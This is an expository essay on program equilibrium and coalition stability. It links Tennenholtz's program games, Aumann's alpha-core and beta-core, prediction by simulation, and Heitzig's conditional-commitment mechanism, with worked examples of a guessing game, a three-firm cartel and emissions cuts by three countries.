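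Theorem 2 does not determine which punishment the program should use. Tennenholtz lets the table of punishments contain any actions that hold a lone deviator to the minimax value. For a pirate that value is 100, since a pirate who defects always gets at least 100. The other two can hold a lone deviator to 100 by both defecting or by both cooperating. A program that cooperates in response to changed code therefore satisfies the theorem, but two pirates who change their code together get 150 each.

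### When punishing one player rewards two

The pirates' program could choose a suitable minimax punishment. The next game has only one minimax punishment, and it fails. Players 1 and 2 each choose C or D. Player 3 chooses N, X or Z and receives the same payoff whatever happens. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| | Player 3 plays N | Player 3 plays X | Player 3 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
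| Both play C | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only player 1 plays D | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only player 2 plays D | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both play D | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

Under N, the pair plays an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The agreed outcome is (C, C, N), which pays them 3 each.

To punish player 1 alone as harshly as possible, player 2 plays C and player 3 plays X. Player 1 then gets 0 whatever they do. Against any other combination, player 1 could get more than 0 by playing D, so this is the only minimax punishment. The program from Theorem 2 uses this punishment against player 1 and its mirror image against player 2, and no single player gains by rewriting their program.

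Now players 1 and 2 both submit programs that always play D. Player 3's program compares player 1's text with its own, finds a mismatch, plays X and stops. Players 1 and 2 each get 4 instead of 3. The punishment fails because it relied on player 2's program playing C, and player 2 has replaced that program.

Neither member has a reason to back out of the joint rewrite. The payoff from X is never more than 4, and a player who restored the old text would play C to help punish the other and would get 0. The rewrite is therefore self-enforcing, so the agreement is not even coalition-proof, although it is a program equilibrium by Theorem 2.

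The remedy is to compare all the texts before acting. If only one member of the pair has changed their text, player 3's program plays X and the other member's program plays C. If both have changed, player 3's program plays Z, and each member of the pair gets 1 whatever they play. Player 3's payoff never changes, so no coalition that includes player 3 can make all its members strictly better off. With this program, (C, C, N) is the outcome of a strong equilibrium.

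Z would also deter a lone deviator here, since 1 is less than 3, so a cautious author could use it against everyone. Separate punishments matter when an agreement gives some player less than 1, because Z is then too mild to deter that player. But separate punishments also make the program longer. Tennenholtz's table needs one punishment per player, while a table that covers every coalition short of the whole group needs 2ⁿ − 2, which is 6 for three players, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The program has to list them all unless a formula can generate them, as it can in the public goods game.

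Player 3's indifference is a weak spot if players can pay each other. All three could move to (D, D, X), where players 1 and 2 get 4 each, and even a small payment would make player 3 better off too. The definition of strong equilibrium doesn't include such payments.

### A guessing game

In the third game, players 1 and 2 each choose the agreed action A or one of two sides, L and R. Player 3 guesses L or R and again has a constant payoff. If players 1 and 2 both choose A, they get 2 each whatever the guess. If they both choose the same side, they get 5 each when player 3 guesses the other side and 0 each when the guess is correct. In every other case, they both get 0.

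A player who abandons A alone gets 0, so only the pair poses a threat. No single action by player 3 hurts the pair in every case, so player 3 has to guess their side to punish them.

Suppose first that player 3's program only compares texts. It detects that both of the pair's programs have changed and guesses L with probability p. The pair can read p in the code before submitting, and then choose the side that player 3 is less likely to guess. Each of them gets 5 times the larger of p and 1 − p. Player 3 does best by guessing each side half the time, but the pair still gets 2.5 each. If player 3's program cannot randomise, the pair gets 5 each. Both payoffs exceed the agreed 2, so comparing code cannot protect the agreement.

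If player 3's program can instead predict what the pair's programs will output, it guesses the pair's side correctly and the pair gets 0. The agreement is then safe unless the pair can make its choice unpredictable.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguish predicting the action a program will take from predicting only the odds of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, against a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3 using an internal random number generator, knowing the odds doesn't help, but predicting the actual move wins every time. If the robot's owner instead chooses at random among three robots that each always play one move, both kinds of prediction reveal the move. So a coin tossed before the pair in the guessing game submit their programs doesn't protect them, because the result is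 already in the code. They need a coin that is tossed after submission and whose result player 3's program cannot read.

Players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves more with a shared hidden coin than with separate coins. With a shared coin, their sides always match and player 3 guesses wrong half the time, so they get 2.5 each. If each flips a separate fair coin, their sides match only half the time, and player 3 guesses wrong in half of those cases, so they get 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25 each. Other odds can't guarantee them more. If they choose L with probabilities a and b, player 3 can hold them to 5 times the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b), and the smaller is never more than 1/4.

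| What player 3's program can find out | Most each gets by choosing sides, with separate coins | The same, with a shared hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| Only whose text has changed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The odds of each side | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| The sides the programs will actually choose | 0 | 0 |

The agreed outcome has a payoff of 2, so it survives wherever the entry is below 2. In Cooper and colleagues' model with shared random numbers, every program receives the same sequence, so the sequence would not serve as a hidden coin.

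### Who moves last: the alpha-core and the beta-core

Game theorists met this problem long before programs, in the theory of the core. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, defined two ways in which a coalition might be able to secure better payoffs for its members. For an outcome on which the players have agreed, they lead to two tests:

- Alpha: the coalition has a joint action that makes all its members better off than under the agreement, whatever the outsiders do.
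- Beta: for every joint action of the outsiders, the coalition has a reply that makes all its members better off than under the agreement.

The alpha-core and beta-core contain the outcomes that no coalition can upset in the alpha and beta senses, respectively. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, explains the difference by the order of moves. Under alpha, the coalition moves first and the outsiders respond to its action, while under beta the outsiders move first and the coalition responds.

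An outcome is therefore in the beta-core if, for each coalition, the outsiders have one punishment that works against every action the coalition might take. For the alpha-core, the punishment may depend on the coalition's action. A single punishment that works against every action also meets this weaker requirement, so every outcome in the beta-core is in the alpha-core.

An "action" here can be a random choice, and Aumann lets the members of a group coordinate their random choices, as if they shared a coin that the other side could not see. In the guessing game, a pair with such a coin can secure 2.5 each even if it moves first, so the agreed payoff of 2 is in neither the alpha core nor the beta core. If the two must flip separate coins, they can secure only 1.25 each by moving first but 2.5 each by moving second, so the agreed payoff is in the alpha core but not the beta core.

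The shared coin removes the advantage of moving last because the two members always have the same payoff when they choose sides. They act like one player against player 3, and Aumann notes that the two definitions coincide in two-person games by von Neumann's minimax theorem. When the members' interests conflict, the two definitions can differ even with a shared coin. Aumann gives an example in which a pair chooses between two joint plans and player 3 chooses between two actions, a and b. The payoffs are those of players 1 and 2.

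| | Player 3 plays a | Player 3 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If player 3 moves first and plays a with probability q, the pair can use plan 1 with probability 1 − q, and both members then average 0. If the pair moves first and uses plan 1 with probability p, player 3 can answer with a, which gives player 2 an average of −p, or with b, which gives player 1 an average of −(1 − p). Player 3 can therefore always hold one of them to −0.5 or less. If an agreement gives each member −0.1, a pair that moves second can deviate and make both members better off, but a pair that moves first cannot, even with a hidden coin.

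### Why comparing code supports the beta-core

Programs that only compare texts put the outsiders in the position of moving first, even though the outsiders' programs act after the coalition has submitted its code. A comparison shows only who has changed their code, and the coalition can read in advance how the outsiders' programs will respond.

One half of the argument constructs a program for any agreed outcome in the beta-core. For such an outcome, the outsiders to each coalition have a punishment against which no reply by the coalition benefits all its members. All players submit Tennenholtz's program with two changes. The modified program stores a punishment for each coalition instead of each player, and it compares all the texts before acting, so it punishes exactly the set of players whose texts differ.

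When a coalition changes its programs, the outsiders play the punishment for that coalition, and at least one member ends up no better off, whatever the new programs do. A member who joins the coalition but keeps the old program text counts as an outsider and helps punish the rest. If all players change their programs, nobody is left to punish them, but by definition they cannot all do better than an outcome in the beta-core. The agreement is therefore a strong equilibrium.

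The other half is to show that comparison cannot protect anything more. Even if some coalition has a profitable reply to every punishment, the outsiders might try to tailor their response to the exact text they receive. In the guessing game, player 3's program could store the most obvious deviating program, the one that always plays L, and guess L if it finds a match. It could also guess one way if the pair's two texts are identical and the other way if they differ.

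The coalition can escape all such tailoring by padding its code:

1. Each member drafts a program that does nothing except output an action, and leaves the choice of action open.
2. Each member adds useless lines until the text differs from every other player's text and from every text stored in the outsiders' programs. The stored texts are finite in number and the supply of useless lines is not, so this is always possible.
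3. Every equality test on the padded texts now gives the same answer, "different", whatever action the programs output. The outsiders' response is therefore fixed.
4. The members read that response in the outsiders' code, choose the reply that benefits them all, and fill it in, changing the padding again if necessary.

So tailored replies are never used, and the coalition faces one fixed punishment, as in the beta test. Tennenholtz's programming language meets the argument's conditions because its programs can test other programs' files only for equality and can assign values to variables they never use.

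By comparing code, programs can therefore sustain exactly the outcomes in the beta-core, provided they can coordinate their random choices as Aumann allows. In Tennenholtz's language each program randomises separately, so the same argument applies to a version of the beta-core in which players randomise separately in both the punishments and the replies.

The padding argument fails once an outsider's program can extract the action from the text, for instance by looking for the line that outputs it, but extracting the action is already a simple form of prediction.

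Critics of both cores doubt that outsiders would carry out such punishments. Chander objects that both concepts assume outsiders would do something close to waging war on the coalition, and that the resulting cores are often too large. In a market with two firms, each can push the other's profit down to zero, so both cores contain every division of the maximum joint profit that gives neither firm a loss. Using programs partly resolves this objection, because a submitted program carries out its threat even if the player who submitted it no longer wants it to. The player must still be willing to submit the program, which is easy if the punishment will never run but harder if the other players' programs sometimes fail by accident.

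### What prediction adds, and what can defeat it

An outsider whose program predicts the coalition's behaviour effectively moves last. If the outsider learns the probabilities of the coalition's joint actions, it can protect any outcome in the alpha-core, including the payoff of −0.1 each in Aumann's example. If it learns the actual actions, it can protect more outcomes, because the coalition no longer benefits even from coordinating on a coin flip hidden from the outsider. The agreement in the guessing game is then stable, although it is in neither of Aumann's cores.

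How much of this advantage survives depends on how the program predicts what the pair will do. One method is to search for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues assume a proof system that proves only true statements, so any prediction it produces is correct. If the search finds nothing, a program in the public goods game can stop contributing, but in the guessing game player 3's best response is to toss a coin, which gives the pair 2.5 each. Two players will therefore profit by making their code too complicated for the search, and player 3 has no harsher response to unreadable programs.

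Simulation does not require readable code, but the pair can also simulate player 3's program. If that program is deterministic and always finishes, the pair can submit programs that run it on the actual texts and choose the side it does not guess, so it always guesses wrong. If player 3's program simulates the pair's programs, each simulation starts another and none finishes.

Player 3 can avoid this by sometimes acting without simulating, as the simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues do. With a small probability ε, player 3's program guesses by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise, it runs player 1's program and guesses the side it chooses. If ε is 0.1 and the pair always chooses L, player 3 is wrong 5% of the time and each member of the pair gets 0.25.

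A pair that simulates player 3 gains little, provided all coins are private. Each member sees only the result of a separate run of player 3's program, which may not match the real guess. Their two simulations can also disagree, and then they choose different sides and get 0. They can get at most about 1.25 each by choosing sides, so the agreement holds. This assumes that player 1's program cannot tell a simulation from the real run.

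Simulation also has a weakness, which Cooper and colleagues demonstrate with another pirate game. Three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, but any two pirates can hire lawyers to enforce a split of 9 each. Programs that compare texts easily deter pirate 1, because the other two both hire lawyers if pirate 1's code changes.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4 and cooperates otherwise. Cooper and colleagues' programs for players without shared random numbers react to what happens in their simulations, so each detects the deviation at most three quarters of the time, and the two do not always detect it together. Pirate 1 averages at least 10.65, more than it would get by cooperating. A program can avoid this problem by comparing texts to decide whether to punish and simulating only to decide how to punish.

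### The same condition in repeated games

Aumann arrived at the beta-core differently, by asking which long-run average payoffs strong equilibria of an endlessly repeated game can produce. These payoffs are exactly the beta-core of the game played once. Aumann thought alpha was more straightforward at first sight, but took this result as a sign that beta might prove more important.

Sorin's *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992) gives a short proof that closely resembles the argument for programs. If a payoff is in the beta-core, the players follow the agreed plan, and if a group deviates, the others switch to the fixed punishment for that group. If the payoff is not in the beta-core, some coalition has a profitable reply to whatever the others do in each round.

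Sorin's proof of the ordinary folk theorem, which covers only single deviators, uses a simpler rule. If several players depart from the plan in the same round, the others punish whichever deviator comes first in a fixed order. Tennenholtz's program follows the same rule, and the game with X and Z shows why it is not enough against pairs.

Repeating the game does not let outsiders predict what the pair will do next. In a repeated guessing game, player 3 can study every side the pair has chosen. But player 3's strategy is fixed when the pair considers deviating, and it determines the odds of each guess after any history. So in every round the pair can choose the side that player 3 is less likely to guess, and average at least 2.5 each. Player 3 sees only the pair's past choices, just as a program that compares texts can detect who has changed but not what they will do.

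In a repeated game, unlike in a program game, deviators keep their gain from the first round. This gain leaves their average payoff unchanged only because the average covers infinitely many rounds.

Ali and Liu (2019) point out in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* that Aumann's concept lets a deviating group commit to a long-term plan even if its members would later want to abandon it. They study schemes in which, given how play will continue, no group can gain by deviating in any round, including punishment rounds.

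Their opening example shows how such a scheme can break up a pair. Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each gets 3 with her favourite roommate, 2 with the other and 1 alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann. If Ann and Bella share, then Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. If they do, the scheme pairs Ann with Carol from the next month onwards. Bella gets 3 for one month and 1 from then on, which is no better than a steady 2 if the future counts for at least half of her total payoff. Carol ends up with her favourite roommate, but punishing Bella is enough to prevent the deviation because it needs her consent.

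Ali and Liu find that a coalition can withstand such punishments only if its members' interests are closely aligned. If their interests differ at all, the others can respond in ways that single out one member. The same contrast appears in the games with programs. When pirate 3 defects, either of the other two can get more than 100 only if the partner gets nothing. In the guessing game, the pair's payoffs are always equal once they choose sides, so player 3 cannot single out either of them.

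Payments between members can align their interests, but Ali and Liu show that this depends on whether the payments are secret. If everyone can observe the payments, the punishments can depend on who paid whom. In a program game, the outsiders' programs could see a payment written into the code, but not a private transfer between the programmers. The pirates' agreement survives even private transfers, because two deviators never collect more than 200 coins between them. The agreement that gives −0.1 each in Aumann's example does not survive them, because the pair's payoffs always add up to 0, so each member gets 0 after equal sharing, even if player 3 predicts every move.

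## Three firms and three countries: conditional commitments and the core

In the guessing game, player 3 had to predict the pair's choice because no single action hurt the pair in every case. Outsiders have an easier task when each player's effort burdens that player and benefits everyone else, because they can always respond to a deviating group by withdrawing their own extra effort. Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, works out which outcomes can survive group deviations in such games. The players submit functions instead of programs, and the functions do not have to match.

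### How the mechanism combines offers

Each player can supply any amount of something that benefits the others, such as cuts in emissions. One amount, the player's baseline, is best for that player whatever the others do, so without an agreement everyone supplies their baseline. Heitzig defines a player's contribution as the amount they supply above their baseline.

The mechanism has three steps:

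1. Each player submits a conditional commitment function, a binding rule that states the most the player will contribute for each combination of contributions by the others. The function may stay flat or rise when another player contributes more, but it may never fall.
2. The mechanism finds the feasible profiles, in which nobody contributes more than their own function allows. If a(i) is player i's contribution, a(−i) the others' contributions and c(i) player i's function, a profile is feasible when a(i) ≤ c(i)(a(−i)) for every player.
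3. It selects the largest feasible profile, and the players must carry it out.

Suppose player 1 offers to contribute 1 if player 2 contributes at least 0.5, and player 2 offers to contribute 0.8 if player 1 contributes at least 0.8. The profile (0, 0) is feasible, and so is any profile in which player 1 contributes between 0.8 and 1 and player 2 between 0.5 and 0.8. The mechanism selects (1, 0.8), the feasible profile with the largest contribution from each player.

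Such a profile always exists because the functions never decrease. Any two feasible profiles can be combined by having each player make the larger of their two contributions. Each player's function already allowed that amount when the others contributed the same or less, so the combined profile is also feasible.

Choosing the largest profile matters most when the offers depend on each other in a circle. Heitzig's example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the leading industrial countries agreed on a package of concessions after long preparation. The records show 22 separate demands that governments made of one another. Heitzig finds that eight commitments would have been enough to produce the same package. Two were unconditional: the United States would reduce inflation and currency fluctuations, and Japan would reduce its trade surplus. The other six formed a circle:

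- The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs.
- France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth.
- Germany would raise its growth if the United Kingdom cut tariffs.
- The United Kingdom would cut tariffs if Japan raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus.
- Japan would raise its growth if Canada did.
- Canada would raise its growth if the United States cut oil imports and reduced inflation.

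All six governments could keep their word by doing nothing on these points, since each would be waiting for another. They could also keep it by all acting, which is the profile the mechanism selects. If one government withdrew its conditional offer, all the conditional offers would lapse and only the two unconditional promises would remain. Heitzig thinks this probably made the package stable against any single government, but cannot test whether it was also stable against groups without knowing what each government wanted.

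Heitzig also considers the reverse rule, under which the functions set minimum contributions and the mechanism selects the smallest profile that meets them all. With offers like those made in Bonn, everyone contributes 0 in every Nash equilibrium under that rule.

The simplest useful offer is a step function. The player names a target profile and promises to contribute their part of it if everyone else contributes at least theirs, and 0 otherwise. Heitzig proves most of the results with step functions alone.

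### The two-player version as a program

Two players can get the same result by submitting programs. Both use the same text except for one line, which holds the player's own function. Player 1's program, with function C, works like this:

1. It checks that player 2's text is identical to its own apart from the line with the function. If it is not, the program outputs 0 and stops.
2. It reads player 2's function, D, from that line.
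3. It outputs the largest x for which some y satisfies both x ≤ C(y) and y ≤ D(x).

Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. Each program calculates only its own player's contribution, but the two contributions are consistent because the feasible set has a single largest profile.

The players must still agree on the common text, but they can make different offers inside it, which copy-matching programs do not allow. A player who abandons the common text gets no contribution from the other. With more players, each program can check every text and output 0 if any of them departs from the template. A coalition that departs from it then gets no contributions from outsiders.

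Reading the function D from the text goes beyond testing for equality and gives player 1's program information about what player 2 will do. In the guessing game, such information let player 3 protect more agreements. Here it protects no additional agreements, because contributing 0 is the outsiders' harshest response to any deviation, so the alpha-core and beta-core coincide. Reading D is still useful because it lets the programs combine offers that nobody coordinated in advance.

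### Which outcomes survive

Heitzig's Theorem 1 covers deviations by one player. An outcome results from some Nash equilibrium of the mechanism exactly when every player does at least as well as they would if everyone contributed 0.

Such an outcome is stable when everyone submits a step function with that outcome as the target. A player who changes their function but still contributes at least their target gains nothing, because the others will not contribute more than their own targets. If the player contributes less than their target, the others drop to 0, and the player gets at most the payoff without cooperation. Conversely, an outcome that leaves someone worse off than no cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because that player can submit a function that is always 0 and do at least as well as without cooperation.

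This leaves many equilibria, including the one in which nobody contributes. Theorem 2 shows which outcomes can survive deviations by groups. An outcome results from some strong equilibrium of the mechanism exactly when it is in the core, defined by assuming that outsiders contribute 0 when a group leaves.

Suppose first that an outcome is not in the core. Then some group has a plan that makes all its members better off even if the outsiders contribute 0. Each member can submit a step function that commits it to its part of the plan if the other members do theirs. The outsiders will contribute at least 0 whatever functions they have submitted, and any extra contribution only helps the group. So the group gains, and the outcome cannot come from a strong equilibrium.

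Suppose the outcome is in the core, everyone submits a step function with that outcome as the target, and a group then changes its functions. If any outsider with a positive target still contributes, every member of the group must be contributing at least as much as before. The members could then all gain only by raising their contributions for each other's benefit, which would also benefit the outsiders. An outcome that allowed this would be inefficient, since some players could gain without anyone losing, so it could not be in the core. If the outsiders instead drop to 0, the group is on its own, and by the definition of the core it cannot make all its members better off.

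The proof needs a refinement for ties, because an outcome can be in the core even when some players could gain while the rest stayed as well off. The general theorem in Heitzig's appendix therefore requires efficiency as a separate condition. The results also cover only functions that players choose without randomising.

With two players, the strong equilibria produce all the efficient outcomes that leave neither player worse off than without cooperation. With three players, the outcomes are limited further because any two players can deviate together.

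Heitzig describes the mechanism as apparently the first one-shot mechanism to implement the core in public goods games, but Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) had a similar result in *Provision of Public Goods*, using a game of private contributions. *Voluntary provision of public goods*, a later summary by Bagnoli, says that when a group is deciding whether to provide a single public good, the game leads exactly to the core if one removes dominated strategies and then counts only equilibria that are robust to small mistakes. Heitzig's result instead uses strong equilibrium, which considers joint deviations directly, and allows contributions of any size.

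### Why the coalition-proof test gives the same answer

Conditional commitments, like copy-matching programs in the prisoner's dilemma, can make a group's agreement to cooperate self-enforcing, because a member who backs out also loses the other members' contributions.

Part 7 of Heitzig's general theorem shows that every coalition-proof equilibrium of the mechanism is then strong, provided one condition holds. Whenever a group has profitable joint deviations, at least one of them must be such that no other deviation would make one member better off without making another worse off. This excludes cases in which a group can always find a slightly better deviation. The condition holds if the number of possible contributions is finite.

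The proof supposes that a coalition-proof equilibrium is not strong and derives a contradiction. Take the smallest group with a profitable deviation, and let it choose one that cannot be improved on, with each member submitting a step function. Since the equilibrium is coalition-proof, some part of this group must be able to gain by deviating again. This subgroup has two options:

- All its members contribute at least as much as the group had planned. The rest of the group then benefits too, or at least loses nothing, so the whole group had a better deviation available after all.
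- Some member contributes less than planned. The rest of the group then contributes 0, and the subgroup still gains. It could therefore have deviated by itself from the start, when the rest would have contributed at least 0. But this makes it a smaller group with a profitable deviation.

Both options contradict the way the group and its deviation were chosen. Both contradictions rely on the assumption that contributions never hurt the other players. Without it, a subgroup could hurt its partners by raising its contributions, or could do better when its partners contribute 0 than when they contribute their original amounts.

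Le Breton, Konishi and Weber, in *Equivalence of Strong and Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria in Games without Spillovers*, found a similar equivalence for games in which players care only about who has chosen the same strategy as they have. The equivalence depends on a player's payoff moving in only one direction as more players make the same choice. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied three players who bargain over which coalition to form. He found that if the game meets a standard condition for a nonempty core, all three join together and their payoffs are in the core, ties aside. If the core is empty, only a pair can form. When players divide a fixed prize, so that one player's gain is another's loss, the strong and coalition-proof tests can give different results.

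### When the core is nonempty

Theorem 2 would be of little use if the core were usually empty. Heitzig gives a sufficient condition for a nonempty core in games where each player's payoff is a benefit from everyone's contributions minus a cost of their own. The condition is that the benefit functions are linear or rise ever more steeply, and the costs can take any form.

The proof shows that a player adds at least as much to a larger group's total payoff as to a smaller group's, which is a standard reason for a core to be nonempty. But it adds up different players' payoffs as if the players could pay each other. Dividing the total in a way that satisfies every group might require payments that the game does not allow, so the proof alone does not show which contributions would satisfy every group.

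Another of Heitzig's results, Theorem 3, fills this gap. The players make their offers one at a time, starting from a position in which everyone's function is always 0. On each turn, the player picks their favourite profile among those the existing offers allow, then makes what Heitzig calls an indifference-curve offer, which accepts any profile at least as good for them as that favourite. Heitzig proves that after everyone has had one turn, the mechanism selects an outcome in the core.

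The final outcome is at least as good for each player as the favourite they picked. If some group could still make all its members better off with the outsiders at 0, each member would prefer the group's plan to their own favourite. The members who made offers earlier would therefore have accepted the plan, so the last member to make an offer could have picked it. That member picked something worse, which contradicts the rule.

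This construction needs neither payments nor rising benefits. In a game with one kind of contribution per player, the core contains at least one outcome if payoffs are continuous and contributions have an upper limit, because each player then always has a favourite to pick. This holds even if benefits level off as contributions grow.

### Three firms that restrict output

Heitzig applies the mechanism to a market with three firms. The price is 4 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to produce, so the profit per unit is 3 minus total output. In a Cournot equilibrium, where each firm chooses its output to maximise its own profit given the others' output, every firm produces 0.75. A firm's contribution is the amount by which it cuts its output below this level, which raises the price for all three.

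Total profit is highest when the cuts add up to 0.75. The firms can share these cuts equally or unequally.

| Arrangement | Outputs of firms 1, 2 and 3 | Price | Profits of firms 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.5625, 0.5625, 0.5625 |
| Equal cartel | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Unequal cartel | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.05 |
| Firms 1 and 2 cooperate without firm 3 | 0.5625, 0.5625, 0.75 | 2.125 | 0.633, 0.633, 0.844 |

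In the unequal cartel, firms 1 and 2 cut their output by 0.35 each and firm 3 by 0.05. All three earn more than they would without cooperation, so by Theorem 1 the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the mechanism. If firm 1 alone withdraws, the others return to an output of 0.75 and firm 1's profit falls from 0.6 to 0.5625.

Firms 1 and 2 can do better by withdrawing from the unequal cartel together. Each offers to cut its output by 0.1875 if the other does. Firm 3's condition fails, so it returns to 0.75, but firms 1 and 2 still earn about 0.633 each instead of 0.6. Neither wants to break the new agreement, because profits would then fall back to their level without cooperation. The unequal cartel is therefore neither strong nor coalition-proof.

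In the core, the cuts total 0.75, no firm cuts more than 0.375, and no two firms together cut more than 21/32 (about 0.656). Each firm therefore makes at least an eighth of the total cut and at most half. Heitzig's example of a core outcome has cuts of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, which give profits of 0.675, 0.75 and 0.825.

The pair's threat depends on firm 3 returning to exactly 0.75. When the others produce less than that, firm 3 would prefer to produce more, but Heitzig rules out outputs above the Cournot level. Without this cap, what the pair can earn depends on how firm 3 responds.

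| Firm 3's response | Firm 3's output | Most that firms 1 and 2 can earn each |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its Cournot output | 0.75 | 0.633 |
| Maximises its own profit, as the pair does | 1 | 0.5 |
| Floods the market until the price no longer exceeds cost | 3 | 0 |

The second row is an example of the merger paradox. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that firms can reduce their joint profit by merging, because the remaining firms respond to the merged firm's lower output. *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) works through the case in which two of three identical firms merge. With Heitzig's numbers, Dunaway's formulas give the merged firm a profit of 1, or 0.5 for each of the original two, less than the 0.5625 each earned before.

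So if firm 3 chose its own best reply, firms 1 and 2 would have no reason to leave the unequal cartel. Economists call the core under this assumption the gamma-core, and Lardon's *The gamma-core in Cournot oligopoly TU-games with capacity constraints* gives conditions under which it is nonempty in Cournot markets. Firm 3's program could also threaten the response in the last row. That threat would protect every efficient division that gives all three firms a profit, as Chander found for two firms, but carrying it out would cost firm 3 its own profit.

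Heitzig notes that the firms' lower output is a club good, which benefits only the members, rather than an ordinary public good. Moving from no cooperation to either cartel raises the price from 1.75 to 2.5 and reduces total output from 2.25 to 1.5. The firms together gain about 0.56, while consumers lose about 1.41 in surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. The consumers submit no functions, so no coalition in the model includes them.

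### Three countries that cut emissions

Heitzig's second example has three countries that decide how much to reduce their emissions. Every reduction benefits all three, but each country pays for its own:

welfare = damage factor × total reduction − (own reduction)² / (2 × cost coefficient).

Countries 1, 2 and 3 have damage factors of 1, 1.5 and 2, and cost coefficients of 2, 1 and 1.5. A higher cost coefficient means cheaper reductions. Without cooperation, each country's best reduction is its damage factor times its cost coefficient, which gives 2, 1.5 and 3.

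The three countries' total welfare is highest when each country takes account of the damage to all three, which makes its reduction 4.5 times its cost coefficient. The reductions are then 9, 4.5 and 6.75, for a total of 20.25. Country 1 makes the largest reduction because its reductions are the cheapest, but it benefits the least from them. Its welfare is 20.25 − 81/4 = 0, compared with 5.5 without cooperation.

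Heitzig says that this outcome is outside the core but that a simple Nash equilibrium of the mechanism can sustain it. The second claim is wrong, because Country 1 can submit a function that is always 0 and get at least 5.5, so it gains by deviating alone. Heitzig makes the same mistake in the last sentence of Theorem 1, which states that a Nash equilibrium can sustain every efficient combination of contributions. The main part of the theorem allows this only for combinations that leave no player worse off than without cooperation.

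Other outcomes in this example show the difference between single deviators and groups.

| Outcome | Reductions by countries 1, 2 and 3 | Welfare of countries 1, 2 and 3 | Survives single deviators | Survives groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2, 1.5, 3 | 5.5, 8.6, 10 | yes | no |
| Highest total welfare | 9, 4.5, 6.75 | 0, 20.3, 25.3 | no | no |
| Countries 1 and 2 bear most of the cost | 7.5, 6.5, 6 | 5.9, 8.9, 28 | yes | no |
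| Every country triples its reduction | 6, 4.5, 9 | 10.5, 19.1, 12 | yes | yes |

In the third outcome, countries 1 and 2 gain slightly from cooperation and country 3 gains much more. If countries 1 and 2 leave together and double their original reductions, to 4 and 3, they get 6 and 10.5. Both are better off, even though country 3 goes back to a reduction of 3.

The last outcome is in the core. If we divide each country's welfare by its damage factor, one more unit of total reduction is worth 1 to each country. In these units, any two countries acting without the third can get a combined welfare of at most 13, by both doubling their original reductions. The agreement gives every pair at least 16.5, so at least one member of any departing pair would lose. Each country also does better than it would alone. Because the outcome is efficient, the three countries together cannot improve on it.

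Total welfare in the last outcome is about 41.6, compared with a maximum of about 45.6. Payments could close this gap, because at the maximum countries 2 and 3 gain about 11.6 and 15.3 over no cooperation, far more than the 5.5 that country 1 loses. Heitzig's general framework allows a contribution to include payments to other players, among other parts, but this example leaves payments out.

Unlike the third firm, a country that returns to its baseline after a pair leaves is making its best reply, because one more unit of reduction is worth the same to it whatever the others do. The example therefore needs no cap on what outsiders may do, though it assumes that they stop cooperating altogether. Chander and Tulkens, in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, also had to specify how the remaining countries would behave before they could prove that the core of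 an environmental agreement is nonempty. They construct a coordinated policy that no smaller group of countries can improve on if the remaining countries behave that way.

### How players might reach the core

Countries are unlikely to calculate a core outcome and all name the same target at once, so Heitzig asks whether they could reach one by adjusting their offers over time. If they use the indifference-curve offers of Theorem 3, a single round is enough, but the result depends heavily on who goes first.

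Suppose the countries make their offers in the order 1, 2, 3. Country 1 sees no offers, so the best it can get is the outcome without cooperation, which gives it 5.5. It offers to accept anything that gives it at least that much. Country 2 picks the best profile it can get from this offer, which would give it about 11.2, and offers to accept anything at least as good. Country 3 then picks the best profile that both will accept. The final reductions are about 7.6, 6.1 and 6.1, and the countries get 5.5, 11.2 and 27.0. This outcome is in the core, but country 1 gains nothing from cooperating.

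Each of the six orders leads to a different corner of the core. Heitzig concedes that the learning rule is not very realistic, since a country that moves early will later realise that it could have got more by offering less. If the countries instead choose their functions once, in an order they all know in advance, and each anticipates how the later ones will respond, the country that moves first has the advantage. Heitzig states without proof that the outcome is then the one the learning rule would produce in the opposite order.

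Under a more cautious rule, one country each year picks its favourite among the profiles that the others' offers allow. It then submits a random mixture of the step function with that favourite as its target and the more generous indifference-curve offer. Heitzig simulated this process 100 times for 30 years each. By the end, all but a very few runs had come close to the core, and the end points seemed to cover the whole core.

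The mathematical results for this rule are weaker than the simulations suggest. By Theorem 4, if the outcomes settle down, they settle in the core with probability 1, but Heitzig only conjectures that they will settle down. According to the paper's abstract, simple learning finds core outcomes, but Heitzig proves convergence only for the indifference-curve offers. If the players start with some offers already in place, even that proof requires further conditions, and a round of updates occasionally ends outside the core.

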